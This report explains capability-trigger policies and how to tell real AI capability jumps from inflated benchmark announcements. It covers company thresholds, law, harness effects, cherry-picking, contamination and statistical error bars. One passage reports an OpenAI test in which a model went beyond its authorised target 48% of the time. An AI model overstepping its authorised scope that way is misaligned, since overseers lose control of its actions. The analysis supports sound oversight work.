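# Telling real AI capability jumps from announcement noise when policy depends on them

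## Capability triggers and the announcements they depend on

A capability trigger is a rule that requires a specified action when there is evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) model has reached a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold. The action might be tighter security around the model, a delay before release or a government inspection. Such rules are appealing because they require expensive precautions only once a model can do the thing that makes them necessary. They are difficult to apply because somebody has to notice when that happens. Whoever must act on the trigger, here called the overseer, may be a regulator, a government institute or a safety body inside the company that built the model. In each case, much of the evidence comes from that company.

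For example, in the first week of August 2026, OpenAI concluded from several days of internal tests that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its own safety policy, in its unreleased model Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) made this public on August 7, and the company paused internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quoted a White House official as saying that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. By September 1, OpenAI had run more tests and decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, as reported in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, along with a *Safety overview* (2026) that described the risks.

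The launch came 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in the testing, but it chose the threshold, judged the results and decided when to publish them. Anyone outside the company who had to make a decision in those weeks relied largely on its posts.

### What a threshold can measure

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest thing to measure. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once that number passes 10²⁵. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most advanced models, applies to models above 10²⁶. A developer knows the figure before training begins, without running a test, and there is little to dispute.

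But compute is a poor proxy for ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a threefold yearly gain in this algorithmic efficiency as an illustration of ordinary progress. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Within a year, an equally capable model would fall below California's threshold. Compute is therefore better for deciding which developers a law covers than for identifying which of their models are dangerous.

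A threshold can also describe ability directly, as OpenAI's Critical level does. Engineers can turn the description into tests, and it applies however little the developer spent on training. But it doesn't account for how much harm would follow. For example, a model that writes working attack code may do little damage if only vetted security teams can use it.

Some policies therefore set their thresholds by estimated risk. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from each route of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage per success. The harm due to AI is that product with AI minus the same product without it. They then multiply the result by a factor for how exposed the model is. The factor is 1 for a public interface, lower for access limited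 to vetted customers, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download.

In a hypothetical example, attackers without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for an expected annual harm of $100 million. With AI, they make 2,000 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the expected harm to $300 million, so AI adds $200 million. If access is limited to vetted users, with an exposure of 0.2, the added harm falls to $40 million. A policy with a threshold of $100 million in added harm would cover a public release but not a restricted release of the same model.

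This comes closest to what people worry about, but its inputs are the least certain. Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values as illustrative priors. Even their starting estimate of the world's yearly cybercrime damage is uncertain. They put it at about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

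The remaining option is to track the speed of AI progress itself, because AI that speeds up AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic does this with a threshold at double the normal rate.

### The biological and cyber thresholds of three developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy with thresholds of this kind. Anterola and colleagues compared the policies' wording on hacking in July 2026, but Google and Anthropic had already updated their policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still had its April 2025 wording when the company applied it to Astra. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way.

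Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using the model. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Lower line: the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a weapon of catastrophic potential. Upper line: it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that new weapons require | No threshold |
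| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat. Critical: an expert can develop a highly novel threat, or the model completes the work with no human involved | High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: it finds and builds zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
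| Google | Uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

The three are fairly close on biology. All of them set a threshold for people who could not make such a weapon by themselves, and Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred. Google has no separate threshold for well-funded teams, but in April it added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

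The triggers differ more in what they compare the model with. OpenAI counts help beyond the tools of 2021, Google compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's upper trigger uses the best models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a model that improved only slightly on last year's would never seem to add much, however dangerous it was. But help that the models of 2023 already gave counts towards Google's trigger and not Anthropic's upper one, so the same experiment could show that a model meets one but not the other.

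The companies' policies differ further on hacking. Anthropic's 2025 policy named cyberattacks as a possible danger but deferred setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. (Anthropic deals with statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, so this gap concerns its voluntary policy.) Google's threshold depends on harm and OpenAI's on ability, so a model can reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google's threshold, as Anterola and colleagues point out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, called the High threshold vague and objected to its emphasis on "automating" attacks, because a model might make human hackers far more effective well before it replaced them.

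Companies also differ in what they do once a model crosses a threshold. At High, OpenAI holds back deployment until it has sufficient safeguards, and at Critical it requires them during development as well. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. If it has reached the critical level, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before any release outside the company. Anthropic began with the strictest rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry,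 which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally.

No row of the table contains a number an overseer could look up. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Google expects "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

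### What the law lets an overseer do

The European Commission has the strongest powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Evidence about capability matters at two points in particular. The AI Act lets the Commission treat a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold, based on criteria including benchmark results and the model's autonomy. A panel of independent scientists can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, which can lead to an evaluation.

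SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework with the thresholds they use to recognise catastrophic capabilities, release a report with each new frontier model, and notify California's emergency services office of critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. The law does not let California stop a model because of its capabilities. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws concern risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

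GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for all three laws. Under the two state laws, as under the frameworks, the developer writes the threshold and runs the tests. The state's main power is to hold the developer to what it has published, which is useful, but a vaguely worded threshold gives the state little to enforce.

The US Congress has enacted nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government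 demand limits on how fast capabilities grow.

### Three meanings of "capability jump"

A headline about a leap in AI can mean at least three things, and a policy may respond to only one of them. Suppose a developer's best model at the end of each quarter gets the scores below on some index, and a policy's threshold is 105.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
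| Score | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 113 | 115 | 117 | 121 | 125 | 129 |
| Gain | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In quarter 4 the score crosses the threshold of 105, the kind of jump that most triggers respond to. Because the score had been rising by a steady 2 points a quarter, anyone could have predicted the date a year earlier. In quarter 5 there is a one-off step of 7 points, 5 more than the trend, and then the old pace resumes from a higher base. Quarter 8 begins a lasting steepening of the trend, to 4 points a quarter.

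Quarter 5 changes nothing for a policy with its threshold at 105, because the safeguards should already be in place, though the press would probably treat that quarter as the big story. Quarter 8 is harder to interpret. Its score of 121 is 2 points above the old trend, which could equally be a small step or the start of a steeper trend, and an overseer has to wait for quarters 9 and 10 to find out which.

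Steps also matter for safety margins. Google sets its alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. In the series above, an alert line 4 points below a threshold gives two quarters of warning at the old pace, but in a quarter like the fifth, a model could cross both lines. Google writes that it may test more often or move the alert line if progress reduces the margin. Choosing the margin is hard, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it could not confidently predict how much margin it had with its techniques.

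### The evidence, and the tests behind it

Most people see the launch post first. The developer writes it, usually to introduce a product, and chooses which results to include. The developer also writes the system card, a longer technical document with test results and safety judgements. Its scope can be narrower than readers assume. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two Anthropic documents from November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company wrote that the model had not met its rate-of-progress threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a prospectus filing a day later, the company wrote that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's research as a whole.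 Someone who read only the card would have misjudged where Anthropic stood.

Outside tests come from government institutes, academics and independent evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. These testers provide a second opinion, but the developer often sets the terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

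Leaks reach an overseer from employees or officials, often through journalists. They can reveal an unannounced model but seldom include enough detail to check a result. Forecasts come from research groups, forecasting platforms and sometimes developers, and concern models that nobody has tested yet. Anthropic's November filing was partly a forecast, which is unusual for evidence that a threshold has been met.

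Most of these documents rely on scores from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. One cyber benchmark that Anterola and colleagues draw on simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. If every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the attack about 19% of the time. A modest improvement in the share of steps completed can therefore make the model about six times as likely to complete the attack.

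The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model in a test. The harness determines the model's prompts, tools, memory, number of attempts and spending limit. A model that solves a problem on 30% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time. If the harness can recognise the correct answer, the same model that would score 30% with a single attempt may be reported as scoring 97%.

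Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Tests for dangerous capabilities need strong elicitation because, as Google's framework warns, other people may try much harder to bring out a capability than the developer's testers did. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

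An overseer with evidence of this sort can raise a false alarm, by acting on a jump that did not happen, or miss a jump that did. OpenAI risked a false alarm in August, when it restricted work on Astra before it knew whether the model had crossed the line. This was precautionary activation, the use of a threshold's safeguards because nobody could rule out a crossing, and later tests supported the decision. A possible miss is harder to spot from outside. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published that view in November, almost four months later.

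## How announced results overstate a model's ability

An accurate score can still cause a false alarm. Developers choose the software a model runs in during a test, how many versions to try, what the model is trained on beforehand and which results go into the launch post. Each choice can make the model look more capable than it is, and most leave traces that outsiders can look for.

### Two scores for one model

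OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The same day, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported both that score and a second one of 62.7%. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, with the same model and the same unpublished tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so a model that wins by trying everything scores low.

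The two tests differed in what Astra could remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory features. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

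| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

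Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, so memory affected its score far more than effort did.

Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI made the case for the adapter's settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on these games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output.

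I think this is a good argument that the higher figure reflects real ability.

ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool use the same settings, any developer can switch them on, and nobody designed them for these games. A harness built for particular tasks can supply the intelligence itself. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's tasks were unpublished. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and people can remember their earlier reasoning as they play.

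ARC Prize still wants the standard score because it allows like-for-like comparison between companies, and because ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should manage without the extra help. Both are reasonable uses of a test, but an overseer asking whether Astra has reached a threshold should care more about the higher figure, since customers and attackers can use the same settings. But to measure how much Astra improved on Sol, the overseer needs to test both with the same harness.

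Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW traced the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and acknowledged using it in its own launch story. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is an eightfold rise instead of a nearly thirteenfold one. The improvement is still very large, and ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" while declining to call it artificial general intelligence (AGI).

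The choice of harness can change which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. But *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, with 81.2% against 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

An outsider can check for a harness effect by comparing the old and new models' memory, tools, number of attempts and spending. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in the table cost more. If the developer used a special harness, the most useful follow-up is to test it on tasks its designers have never seen.

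### Picking the best of many attempts

Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of a model, all with a true score of 70 on some test. Each measured score has a standard error of 1.5, meaning that chance typically moves it by about 1.5 points. The developer publishes only the highest. For 20 independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 1.87 standard errors above the mean:

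70 + 1.87 × 1.5 ≈ 72.8

The announced model appears almost 3 points better than it is, though nobody has misreported anything. With 5 variants the expected best score is about 71.7, and with 100 it is about 73.8. (Similar variants tested on the same questions tend to share their luck, which makes the effect smaller.)

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies could raise their ratings on Chatbot Arena, then the best-known public ranking of chatbots, by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Visitors to the site compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. The operators let some companies test unreleased models privately, and Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also entered two identical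 copies of a model and got ratings 17 points apart.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that companies had very unequal access to Chatbot Arena's data. OpenAI had received an estimated 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. In the paper's experiments, training on such data improved results on Arena-style questions by up to 112% in relative terms. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies that benefited.

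LMArena, the ranking's operator, disputed many of the paper's numbers. It said it published a score only for the model a company released, so companies couldn't simply report their best test result. It also objected to the assumption that all variants are equally good, comparing it to assuming that the best three-point shooter in basketball is just the luckiest of many identical players.

The objection is partly right. Suppose the 20 variants' true scores differ, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Real differences and chance together now give measured scores a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the expected best score is about 74. On average, half of that 4-point lead is real, so the company has found a better model, with a true score of about 72, but has overstated its score by about 2 points.

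LMArena's publication rule doesn't remove this overstatement if the company uses test scores to choose which model to release and the votes behind those scores still count. New votes dilute it. If nine-tenths of a model's votes arrive after the choice, about a tenth of the overstatement remains.

The version of Llama 4 that ranked near the top of the Arena was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one Meta offered for download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results, according to TNW.

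A developer can also choose the highest-scoring setting instead of the highest-scoring variant. Astra's six adapter scores average 98.3%, and OpenAI's headline used the highest, 99.9%. This selection added at most a point or two, much less than the effect of the harness. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves.

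Outsiders usually can't see how many attempts were discarded, so an overseer has to ask for the number or run the released model again on fresh questions. On the retest, the model should keep only the part of its lead that didn't come from luck in the first test.

### Contamination and practice for the test

A model may score well on a test because its training data included the questions or their solutions, often taken from the internet. This problem, called contamination, is hard to rule out because developers train on enormous collections of text and rarely let outsiders search them.

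SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing 500 real problems in open-source software, and the human fixes are public. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that contamination and flawed tests had made the benchmark a poor measure of progress at the frontier.

The usual defence is a held-out test, made of items the developer has not seen and so cannot train on. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that drew 15,154 entries, in which the top score was 24% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Keeping tasks private is harder with commercial models, because the tester must send the tasks to the company's servers. ARC Prize requires the companies not to retain the data, but calls these tasks "semi-private" because some may leak anyway.

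ARC Prize also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. An unusually high public score suggests that a model has learned the public tasks, although the two sets may differ in difficulty. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize considers the public games harder and accepts a difference of up to 15 points when it verifies outside submissions. Sol still scored higher on the public games, with 13.3% against 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The public set has only 25 games, so this gap is little more than a reason to investigate further.

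Keeping test questions private doesn't prevent a subtler problem, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). A developer who knows that a benchmark uses multiple-choice questions or school mathematics can include many similar exercises in training. The training data contains no actual test questions, and the practice is not cheating. But it makes comparisons misleading, because one model may have been trained on more of these exercises than another.

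"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" reports tests of more than fifty models on two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. Newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant exercises and retested them. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared, which suggests that much of it had come from preparation for these kinds of test.

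If a developer has trained a model heavily on hacking exercises and it can now hack, the ability is real and the threshold applies. But an overseer would be wrong to take the higher score as a sign that the model has improved at everything else.

Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers, has since written a book about why benchmarks worked as well as they did. He uses older image-recognition tests as an example of benchmarks working well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* cites the same evidence, a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same.

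In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt explains that older models all learned from the same training set, whereas testers of today's language models neither know nor control what a model was trained on. A weaker model can therefore now outscore a stronger one if its training prepared it better for the test. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

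One proposed fix is to give every model the same training before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried this in 2025 with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and found that rankings on different benchmarks agreed much better afterwards. However, outsiders often can't train the most advanced models. They can instead change the format of the questions, or test the same skill in an unfamiliar setting, and see how much the score drops.

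### Choosing what to show

A new model that was only as capable as its predecessor would still score higher by chance on about ten of twenty noisy benchmarks. A launch post that showed only those results would look like steady progress.

OpenAI's post for Astra opens with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. More modest gains appear further down. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Astra scored 72.6% to Sol's 65.7%, though Astra took only about half as long.

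Results on other tests were more mixed. TNW reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra made up far fewer facts than its predecessor but did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work. The omission is awkward because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. The missing result isn't necessarily bad, but an overseer should ask about it.

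The choice of baseline can also make a model look better than it is. In a test OpenAI built itself, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. The quoted condition is attached only to Sol's result. If Astra had the safeguards switched on, the comparison would be much weaker evidence about the model itself.

The scores a launch post gives for rival models can also change after publication. According to TNW, *Fortune* compared archived copies of Astra's launch post and found that five figures had been changed. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score dropped from 87.8% to 78%, which improved Astra's relative position by almost ten points, and was later raised to 83%. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some edits helped rivals. Sol's ExploitBench score, for example, rose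 from 5.5% to 11.5%, which cut Astra's apparent advantage from about 18 times Sol's score to about 9 times. But the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers cannot buy.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI also offered an innocent explanation, that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would be an easy improvement. Reuel and Hardy found it hard to judge the hallucination result because the system card omitted even the number of test questions.

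Early opinions are also filtered, because the first reviews of a model tend to come from people its developer picked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the model looked like a genuine advance, but complained that enthusiasts had received early access and sceptics had not. As a long-standing critic of the industry, he has an interest in the matter.

Outsiders can spot much of this overstatement by keeping records. A list of the benchmarks in a company's earlier launch posts shows which ones the new post omits, and a saved copy of the new post reveals later edits. The best check on the scores a company reports for its rivals is the rivals' own documentation, provided the test conditions match.

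### Passing the test and doing the job

A benchmark score can be free of all these problems and still be a poor measure of useful work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined this for SWE-bench Verified, which counts a fix as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the software also reads the code and decides whether to accept it.

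METR hired four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 code changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell them whether a person or a machine had written each change. The models had attempted 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. For the main analysis, maintainers saw only changes that had passed the automated tests, and METR counted the rest as failures.

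Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. For example, suppose a model passes the tests on 50 of 100 problems and maintainers would accept 17 of its fixes. The benchmark would report 50%, but the adjusted score is 17% / 0.68 = 25%.

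That example is close to what METR found. After the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes, and the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than on the benchmark (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejections were about style or the project's coding standards. In more serious cases, the change broke something else or failed to fix the original problem.

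The human baseline is the weakest part of the calculation. It rests on 47 fixes, and METR's error estimates leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. But METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any change that a maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to acceptable, and the scores were again about half of the benchmark's. The automated tests rarely rejected valid fixes. In a small check of 27 problems, they had done so for only one.

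METR cautioned that the study doesn't show the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and revise their work. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The reviewing conditions were also artificial because maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

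Weak evidence suggests the benchmark also exaggerated the speed of progress. Its scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' adjusted approval rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain for an overseer to rely on. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 50% rejection rate may not apply to the models of late 2026.

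Applying the same discount to dangerous capabilities would be even riskier. A maintainer may reject working code because it is untidy and hard to maintain, but an attacker needs code that works once. For a hacking threshold, the relevant failures are those where the program doesn't work. The study's method transfers better than its number. In that method, people who do the job judge a sample of the outputs that passed, mixed with some human work, without knowing which is which.

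## Telling a real improvement from measurement noise

Even if an overseer runs two models in the same harness, on questions neither has seen, the new one may score higher by luck. A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written, and a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to account for both kinds of chance. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treated a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, as pollsters treat the voters they survey, and used formulas that other sciences apply to experiments. Miller complained that the industry habitually printed the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

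### Four points on 198 questions

Suppose an old and a new model each answer 198 questions once. (GPQA Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, is this size.)

| | New model right | New model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 162 | 6 |
| Old model wrong | 14 | 16 |

The old model has 168 right answers, or 84.8%, and the new one has 176, or 88.9%. The gain is 8 questions, or 4.0 percentage points. For a share p of right answers on n independent questions, the standard error is

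√(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 2.55 points for the old model and 2.23 for the new one. An outsider who knows only the two scores has to treat them as separate samples and combine the errors:

√(2.55² + 2.23²) ≈ 3.4 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from −2.6 to 10.7 points.

That calculation wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. On 178 of them they did equally well, and those questions don't help to show which model is better. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question: +1 where only the new model is right, −1 where only the old one is, and 0 elsewhere. The standard error of the average difference is

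√((14 + 6)/198 − 0.040²) / √198 ≈ 2.2 points

The interval shrinks to between −0.4 and 8.4 points. It still includes zero, so by the usual convention the gain is not statistically significant. You can also check this without a formula. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 questions they disagreed on would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time.

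This doesn't show that the models are equal, because the same interval includes a gain of 8 points, twice the one observed. As a rule, the smallest true gap that a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 6.3 points. If the new model really were 4 points better, a test like this would show a significant gain less than half the time, and detecting the gain 80% of the time would take about 480 questions. In Miller's own example, which assumes that the models agree less often, the smallest detectable gap with 198 questions is 13.2 points.

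Asking each question several times makes smaller differences between models detectable. In Miller's example, ten answers per question from each model lower the smallest detectable gap to 7.5 points. More answers would add little, because they reduce chance variation in the models' answers but not in which questions were on the test.

How much this matters depends on which kind of luck is larger. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both across many benchmarks and model pairs. In paired comparisons, the noise from answering usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions, so repeated answers are often worth paying for. For two typical models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculated how large a gap has to be before it counts as significant:

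| Method | Smallest significant gap |
| --- | --- |
| Separate samples, one answer each | 11 points |
| Separate samples, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer each | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Some evaluators run a benchmark several times and report only how much the total score varies between runs. Wang objected that this ignores the chance involved in which questions are on the test. If a model always gave the same answers, its score would appear to have no measurement error, even on a ten-question test.

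The paired formula needs question-by-question results, which companies rarely publish. But Wang found that on many benchmarks, the paired standard error with one answer per question is close to the ordinary standard error of a single model's score. In the example above, the new model's standard error and the paired one were both 2.2 points. An overseer with only a launch post can therefore roughly estimate the noise from the score and the number of questions, though the estimate will be too low if the questions are related to one another.

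### Related questions and small tests

Reading tests often have many questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so ten such questions contain less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller's correction adds up how far the scores within each group rise and fall together:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If the scores in a group are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If they always match, each group counts as a single question.

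Accounting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On a mathematics test that repeats the same 250 problems in ten languages, it nearly doubled. In the 198-question example, suppose the questions came in groups of three and the differences between the models had a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The variance would double, and the paired standard error would rise from 2.2 to 3.2 points.

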